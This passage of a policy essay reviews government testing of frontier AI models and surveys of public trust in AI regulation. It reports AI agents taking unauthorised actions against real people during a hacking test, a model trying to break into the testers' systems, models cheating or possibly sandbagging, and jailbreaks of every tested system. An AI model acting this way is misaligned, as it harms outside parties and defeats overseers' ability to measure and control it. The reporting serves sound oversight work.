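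Qiao and colleagues do not treat these results as a judgment on any one country, so the averages do not establish how China is doing. They recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with limits set in advance, when the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the report's leaders, also chairs the EU's Scientific Panel (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), so the two systems can draw on some of the same advice even though their laws differ greatly.

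The Interim Measures have a gap like the one in Europe, because they exclude companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. If a Chinese laboratory's unreleased model broke into another company's computer systems, the laboratory would be subject to China's cybersecurity laws, but the filing system would not have required anyone to test the model beforehand.

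### What compulsion has obtained so far

Legal powers are most effective at making every company take part. AISI has worked closely with three leading developers but relies on the others to join voluntarily. The AI Office could send questions to companies on three continents, including those that had not signed its code of practice. According to Christoph, the Commission told companies outside the code to expect more requests and more detailed ones, so Meta could not escape scrutiny by refusing to sign. In China, a company cannot offer a chatbot to the public unless it is tested.

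The EU's legal powers have also produced answers that voluntary cooperation did not, at least in the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic. The report on the German wiki is less clear evidence, because OpenAI filed it after outside researchers had made the incident public and might have sent the Commission something even without those powers.

Voluntary access has done better than legal powers at getting expert testers to a new model early. AISI was already testing Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026. In May, KFGO reported that OpenAI was offering the EU access to its cyber model, but that the Commission's talks with Anthropic were not far enough along for officials to speculate about access. By June, Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA. The EU was then within weeks of being able to demand access, while Britain had no prospect of gaining that power. Having a team that the company already trusted and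 that could start work at once evidently mattered more than having legal powers that were about to take effect.

Since August, the EU's AI Office has in principle been able to order a company to open a model for evaluation and fine it for refusing. Britain has no such power, so when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, the institute could only wait. Few developers would want to lose the EU market of about 450 million people, but a company might still find it harder to defy the US government than the EU.

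By early December, the Commission had not yet announced any compulsory model evaluations, restrictions or fines. A demand for access to a model would test the AI Office's staff as much as the law, because the developer would soon find out whether the staff examining it knew what to look for.

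## What government tests of AI models have shown

In May 2023 Eric Schmidt doubted that anyone in government could get AI right. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart have since published enough test results to check part of that claim. There is now a good deal of evidence that officials can find out what AI models are capable of, which they have to do first if they are to get AI right. There is much less evidence that their findings have changed what companies build or sell.

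### How a test is run

Judging by AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and the institute's accounts of individual tests, testing a frontier model involves five stages:

1. The developer lets the testers use the model, ideally before its release. For some tests it switches off the safeguards, so that the results show what the model could do for someone who had got round them.
2. Specialists write the tasks, which range from exam questions to projects that would take a professional several days. They also measure how well human experts do, or estimate how long an expert would need.
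3. The testers give the model tools, such as web search, and a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. A model may fail a task once and manage it the next time, so AISI usually gives it ten attempts.
4. Software marks the simple tasks, and other AI models mark long answers against a list of criteria. AISI also checked some of these marks by trying out a model's laboratory instructions in a real laboratory.
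5. The testers share their findings with the developer and other parts of government, and decide how much to publish.

The third stage can change the result a good deal. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one leading model, and its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version needed only about 13 per cent as many tokens as a basic one to reach the same success rate. A government's score is therefore closer to a minimum than to a measure of what a determined user could get out of the model.

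### Results from 2023 to 2025

In the autumn of 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. The model matched or somewhat outperformed the best earlier models on most tasks, but publicly known tricks usually got past its built-in safeguards. Anthropic had been selling the model for four weeks when the institutes published these results in November.

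A year later AISI had tested more than 30 systems, enough to show trends. The table gives the best models' results at each date, using figures in AISI's report.

| Task | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks suited to an apprentice | Under 9% solved (late 2023) | 50% solved |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved |
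| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | Under 5% solved (early 2023) | Over 60% solved |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with people holding PhDs | About 40% below the experts (2022) | About 60% above the experts |

The human experts scored only 38 per cent on the biology questions, so a model that did 60 per cent better still got about four in ten wrong. The self-copying tasks were much easier than real self-copying, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed at it outside a laboratory.

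An experiment with people gives a better idea of practical risk. AISI asked non-experts to write a plan for difficult laboratory work with viruses. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan of those with only the internet. If one in ten people in the internet group had succeeded, for example, about one in three in the AI group would have. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, but AISI says its internal studies also found that novices could complete hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

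The institute also found a "universal jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that works for many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it tested. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against most heavily, and other safeguards had improved much less. More capable models were hardly any harder to break, so AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the company put into them. If so, a law could reasonably require companies to make that effort.

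AISI's researchers also studied political persuasion, and *Science* published the results in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part in the experiments, which covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to about 50 per cent more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive models packed their answers with factual claims, which were more often false than those of less persuasive models. Few companies would have had much reason to run experiments on this scale and publish that result.

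### The simulated company networks

AISI tests AI models' hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which are computer networks built to resemble a real organisation's. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73 per cent of separate expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. The ranges had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether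 it could break into a well-defended company.

A newer version of Mythos Preview, which the institute tested a month later, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months building Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the test, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weaknesses for the models to find.

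Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI tried them on it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April.

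*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards were off. Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI was responding to alarms, and one of the usual Windows defences was off for technical reasons. The network was small, used no cloud services, and lacked security updates from September onwards. A setup mistake by AISI also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

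That mistake makes the result less impressive, because the models could skip a stage the designers meant to be difficult. The mistake probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same faulty network and still failed. The attempts were also cheap enough that someone with a similarly capable model without safeguards could make about 60 of them for $10,000.

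### How closely open-weight models follow

Few people outside OpenAI can use GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. How soon open-weight models catch up therefore matters as much as what the best closed models can do.

AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a freely available model could match GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking between March and June 2027. That estimate is extrapolated from a few models, but companies deciding how quickly to improve their security would be unwise to count on having much longer.

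The American testing centre, then called CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind when it averaged results across hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI (2026) used a method that examiners developed for comparing students. It gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ, and assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

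p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so that a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then finds the scores that best fit all the results. On its published scale, where 200 points triple the odds of success, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 800. For any given task, GPT-5.5's odds of success were thus more than ten times as high.

DeepSeek reported that its model matched American ones released only two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included private ones that DeepSeek could hardly have trained for. On a private software test, for instance, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent against 60 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, although the two were almost level on a well-known science test. In 2023 British ministers had complained that outsiders could not verify what developers reported about their models. In this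 case CAISI, a small government team, checked DeepSeek's account and found it too flattering.

CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, because it could run the published weights on rented computers. It can't test an American company's unreleased model this way.

### The American reports on Chinese models

The Trump administration had told CAISI to study Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI's first large report, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious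 instructions planted to divert them from their task.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". That finding suited him, but CAISI's later reports were less favourable to American models. In 2025 it had found one American model 35 per cent cheaper than DeepSeek's best for similar results, but by May 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called that Chinese model probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released. NIST (2026) added that it seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that users who ran it themselves could still get round its safeguards.

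CAISI dated the GLM-5.2 assessment 8 July, a month after the White House had told it to stop publishing and eight days after Senator Budd asked officials to let it resume. Later in July, the British and American institutes jointly tested the hacking ability of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) evidently dates from before the developer published the weights, when a warning could still affect that decision. NIST also lists an evaluation of GLM-5.3, which came out in August. The Associated Press's November report that the centre was still not publishing was therefore too sweeping, at least for Chinese models.

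The halt seems to have ended any prospect of regular public reports on American models. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) says CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations by then. NIST's list shows far fewer, so that figure may include tests that CAISI completed but did not publish. Even before June, American models appeared in CAISI's reports mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. An American company choosing a model can now read its government's findings on the faults of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, but not on those of the American models it is more likely to buy.

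### What the results say about the testers

This work is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody in government could understand frontier AI. The tests required people who could build a realistic network, judge laboratory work and notice when a developer's numbers were too good. AISI has run many of the same hacking tests since 2023, so it could say how much better Mythos was than its predecessors. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* describes this as an advantage. Britain and America are not the only countries with this skill. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute tested GLM-5.3 and found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code.

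The testers have also made serious mistakes. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside the test. Forkast reports 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. In response to the incident, it suspended its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. AISI says in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it resumed most of its testing at the end of September.

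OpenAI and Anthropic had lost control of their own tests in much the same way, so AISI was probably no less competent than the companies it examines. But the public might expect a government tester to be more careful than the companies, and Britain could not run some of its most important tests for almost two months.

AISI's staff also underestimated how fast the models were improving. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, wrote that they had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. The test took five months of work, but it could no longer distinguish between the two strongest models AISI tried on it, except by speed and cost. The pacing problem affects teams of specialists as well as legislatures.

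### Models that recognise a test

A frontier model can often tell that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that this matters because a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in ordinary use.

The two possibilities affect different results. A model that breaks into a simulated network has the ability to do so, whether or not it detected the simulation. Sandbagging could only make it look weaker, so the Zero Energy result still stands as a minimum estimate of ability. Tests of whether a model behaves honestly or obeys instructions are much more vulnerable, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

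AISI tests behaviour as well as ability. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of a research assistant in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also had to check whether the models could distinguish the simulation from real work, since finding no sabotage would mean little if they could. This problem has since grown. In one government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in such an evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Considering the possibility doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but testers can't easily rule out that it does.

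Testers look for signs of this in the text a model writes while working through a problem. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, warns that Mythos has behaved as though it recognised a test without mentioning it in that text. AISI found that its methods for detecting sandbagging became less accurate on a larger model doing a harder task. Up to late 2025, AISI had seen models sandbag only when researchers told them to.

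Models also cheat, which can make them look more capable than they are. The AI Security Institute built a monitor to catch cheating and treats the counts as minimums, because the monitor may miss cases. In one test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, but it did no damage.

Better tests may solve some of these problems, but AISI has no right to see how companies train their models, so it has to infer a model's aims from its behaviour. Even when AISI measures a model correctly, the developer decides what to do about the result.

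### Cases in which a finding changed a product

In the clearest cases, government tests led companies to repair their safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. It also credited AISI with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, some of which led to changes. The same month, Anthropic said it had restructured part of its safeguards because of a weakness the government testers found.

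These cases come from the companies, which had reasons to present the cooperation as a success, but they described specific faults and repairs. The time AISI's experts needed to break a model's safeguards rose from 10 minutes to seven hours. This is weaker evidence, because AISI attributes the rise to several things the companies did, including work they would probably have done anyway.

There is one well-documented case of a government delaying an American model's general release. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. AP (2026) reported on 26 June that OpenAI was complying. The general release followed on 9 July, after technical testing and talks with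 the company, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

It is less clear that a test result caused the delay. The White House made its request while it was still building its testing framework, and published no finding about what was wrong with the model. An official later insisted that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That is legally correct, but the Commerce Department had just forced two of Anthropic's models off the market by banning foreign users, and OpenAI may well have thought refusing was risky.

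Government had less influence on how OpenAI handled its later models. In August, OpenAI said its early tests of Astra could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest category in its safety policy. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it about a week later with that rating. AISI's results supported the rating but were not published until 1 December. They may have had more effect on the likely victims of an attack, since the National Cyber Security Centre used them to urge organisations to reassess their defences.

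The documented cases therefore amount to only some repaired safeguards and one delay of about two weeks. None involved a company cancelling or postponing a release because of a test result that a government had published. There may be other cases, because AISI and CAISI share many findings only in private. They could publish the number of faults they reported and the number that companies fixed, since these totals would not help criminals.

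## Whether the public and AI experts trust governments to regulate AI

Most Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI well, and the share who do has grown since the testing institutes were new. In August 2024 Pew Research Center (2025), a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked 5,410 adults how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and 62 per cent said not too much or none. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure was 67 per cent when Pew put the question to 5,119 adults in February 2026. With samples of this size, chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise of five points.

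Pew also surveyed about 1,000 AI experts working in the United States in 2024, finding them mainly through AI conferences. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the experts' answers with the public's. The table combines the two reports and gives the share of each group with little or no confidence.

| | In the US government to regulate AI effectively | In US companies to develop and use AI responsibly |
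|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2024 | 53% | 55% |
| All adults, 2024 | 62% | 59% |
| All adults, 2026 | 67% | 59% |
| Republicans, 2024 | 70% | 60% |
| Republicans, 2026 | 61% | 53% |
| Democrats, 2024 | 54% | 59% |
| Democrats, 2026 | 74% | 65% |

The small overall change combines two larger, opposite ones. Democrats lost confidence in the government and Republicans gained some, which made Republicans the more confident party. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, while the American testing centre kept its voluntary agreements and much of its work. Many people's answers therefore probably reflected their opinion of the president more than anything the government had done about AI.

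### The comparison with 2023

Pew's first figure dates from nine months after the Bletchley summit, so it doesn't measure opinion before the summit. It is still a usable baseline because the American institute signed its first testing agreements that month and the public had seen few results from either institute.

Most polls from 2023 did not measure trust in governments to regulate AI. In May of that year, Pew found that 70 per cent of Americans who had heard of AI had little or no trust in companies to use it responsibly. That is higher than the later 59 per cent, but Pew worded the question differently and left out people who had never heard of AI, so the difference is not good evidence that trust in companies grew.

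General unease about AI is easier to track over time than trust in regulation. According to McClain and colleagues, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from about four in ten in 2021 and 2022 to about half in 2023, and was still 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in June 2025. The rise came before governments founded the AI safety institutes, and founding them did not reverse it. In Britain, the share who thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46 per cent in 2023 to 38 per cent in 2026, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

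None of this is strong evidence against the institutes. Few people have probably heard of them, and their reports on hacking and biological weapons were unlikely to reassure those who had.

### Wanting rules from a government one doubts

Whether people want regulation is a different question from whether they trust the government to do it well, and on the first Americans largely agree. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that 66 per cent wanted more regulation, six points more than the previous December, and 12 per cent wanted less. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more. Navigator is a progressive polling group, but other pollsters got similar results that autumn:

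- 74 per cent of voters in a Harvard/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).
- 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- Eight in ten thought the government should make it a priority to protect American workers and keep AI under human control, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

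These percentages probably overstate support for regulation somewhat. Few people will tell a pollster that they oppose safety or independence, and support might well fall if the question mentioned a drawback, such as a longer wait for new models.

Many Democrats evidently want more regulation of AI but doubt the government's ability to provide it. In Navigator's poll, 74 per cent of them wanted more regulation. In Pew's, eight months earlier, 74 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If both figures described the same people, at least 48 per cent would hold both views. This is only a rough estimate, because the polls used different samples and Pew counts independents who lean towards the Democrats as Democrats.

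Someone can consistently think that the country needs a law on AI and that the politicians now in office would write a bad one or not bother. An October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll suggests the second worry, since most voters wanted new regulations and thought that neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks of AI seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). The voters' complaint was about willingness to act, whereas Eric Schmidt's in 2023 was about understanding. Pew's question does not distinguish between the two complaints, although hiring experts would address only Schmidt's.

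### Whether people would rather trust companies

In 2026, 67 per cent of Americans lacked confidence in the government, compared with 59 per cent who lacked confidence in AI companies. Two years earlier the difference was three points, and Democrats trusted the government slightly more than the companies.

This gives little support to Schmidt's proposal that the leading companies agree on limits among themselves, because most people lacked confidence in the companies too. Pew also asked about two different jobs, and a person may expect a company to be fairly careful with its own products without wanting it to write the rules for its whole industry.

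Navigator asked more directly whom people trusted to regulate AI, and independent experts outside government and the industry came first. That looks like support for a nonprofit such as METR, or for the licensed private regulators that Dean Ball proposes, but the public might be just as happy with an agency that employed such experts and kept politicians at a distance. A "bipartisan" agency suggests roughly that arrangement. That autumn, the American testing centre was moving closer to politicians, with its officials reporting informally to the White House.

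### Britain and the European Union

People elsewhere often trust their own governments more to regulate AI. In the spring of 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all or not sure. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) drew on interviews with 28,333 adults outside the United States and 3,605 Americans. The table shows the percentage in selected countries who answered "a lot" or "some".

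| People surveyed in | Trust own country | Trust the EU | Trust the United States | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| France | 47 | 47 | 21 | 17 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Median of all 25 countries | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

In Britain, 57 per cent trusted their country to regulate AI, though only 12 per cent had a lot of trust. Another 30 per cent did not trust it. Ipsos's 2026 survey found that 37 per cent of Britons trusted AI-using companies to protect their personal data, against an average of 47 per cent across 32 countries. Protecting data and regulating AI are different tasks, but these figures give little reason to think the British would rather leave AI to business.

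Across the nine EU members in the survey, a median of 54 per cent of people trusted the EU to regulate AI and 55 per cent trusted their own country to do so. Greeks were the exception, trusting the EU much more than their own country.

Estimates of Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI vary between surveys, so any single percentage should be treated with care. In Pew's international survey in March 2025, 47 per cent of Americans distrusted "the United States" to regulate AI, while 62 and 67 per cent lacked confidence in "the U.S. government" in Pew's other two surveys. Respondents may feel more warmly about the country than about its government. In another international survey, 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, against an average of 54 per cent. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, reports that this was the lowest figure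 of any country surveyed. In Pew's international survey, five countries ranked below the United States. Changes in answers to the same question over time are more informative than these rankings.

Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) includes a chapter comparing trust in China, the United States and the EU as regulators of AI. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) lists Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka among the places where people trusted China more than its rivals. In 2025, Indonesians and South Africans already trusted China more than the United States.

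### What the surveys mean for the claim of legitimacy

Rishi Sunak argued in 2023 that governments are entitled to make rules for AI, and no survey can settle whether he was right. An elected government with 22 per cent trust, like Greece's, still has the authority to pass a law.

The surveys show that Sunak was largely right that people accept the state as the right body to make those rules. Three-quarters of American voters want a government agency to regulate AI, even though most Americans have little confidence in their government. In Britain, more people trust the country to regulate AI than distrust it. The surveys support Sunak less if he meant that people would accept a judgment because it came from a government. Two-thirds of Americans doubt their government's ability to regulate AI, so if an American agency declared a model safe, publishing the evidence would matter more than it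 might in Germany.

People also trust bodies that have no claim to legitimacy in Sunak's sense. The British trusted the EU to regulate AI about as much as they trusted their own country, five years after leaving the EU and losing any say in its laws. Indonesians who trust China to regulate AI cannot vote out its government. People can believe that a foreign power would regulate AI well without agreeing that it should regulate AI for them.

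### Why trust is poor evidence of competence

In Pew's 2025 survey, 89 per cent of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, the highest share in any country surveyed. But only 46 per cent said they had heard or read even a little about AI, so many of those who trusted India to regulate it must have been expressing general confidence in the country or its government, not a view of its AI policy.

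In Pew's survey, 71 per cent of Germans trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 38 per cent of Greeks. The AI Office enforces the same rules for general-purpose models in every member state, so this gap suggests that people were not judging its work. They also had almost no work to judge, because Pew finished its interviews in April 2025, before the duties for these models began to apply.

Trust in the EU to regulate AI is closely linked to opinions of the EU as a whole. In Poland, 61 per cent of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17 per cent of those with an unfavourable view, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). In Germany, 43 per cent of people who liked the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78 per cent of the rest. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi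 (2025), in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, found that supporters of the governing party had more trust in their own country to regulate AI in most countries. People who felt more excited than concerned about AI were also more trusting in 19 countries. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it cannot show whether being less worried about AI leads people to trust the regulator or trusting the regulator makes them less worried.

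### What AI experts add

AI experts are more likely than the public to know whether officials understand the technology, so their doubts deserve more weight. In 2024, 53 per cent of them had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. They were less sceptical than the public, but most still agreed with the pessimists of 2023, at least about the United States.

Self-interest does not obviously explain the experts' doubts about government regulation. Where they worked seems to have influenced their views of companies, since 60 per cent of those at universities lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those in private business. But the two groups held similar views on the government's ability to regulate. The experts were not simply hostile to regulation either. Like the public, they wanted more regulation than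 they expected to get, and more of them worried that the government would do too little than that it would go too far.

But these experts know about AI, and most have probably never worked for a regulator or seen one up close. They may underestimate what a small agency can do with good staff, or fail to foresee that a new administration will dismiss those staff. Pew also surveyed them in 2024, before the British and American institutes had published most of their test results and before the AI Office had any powers. Researchers and developers who have since dealt with these bodies could judge them better, particularly on whether officials asked the right questions and understood the answers.
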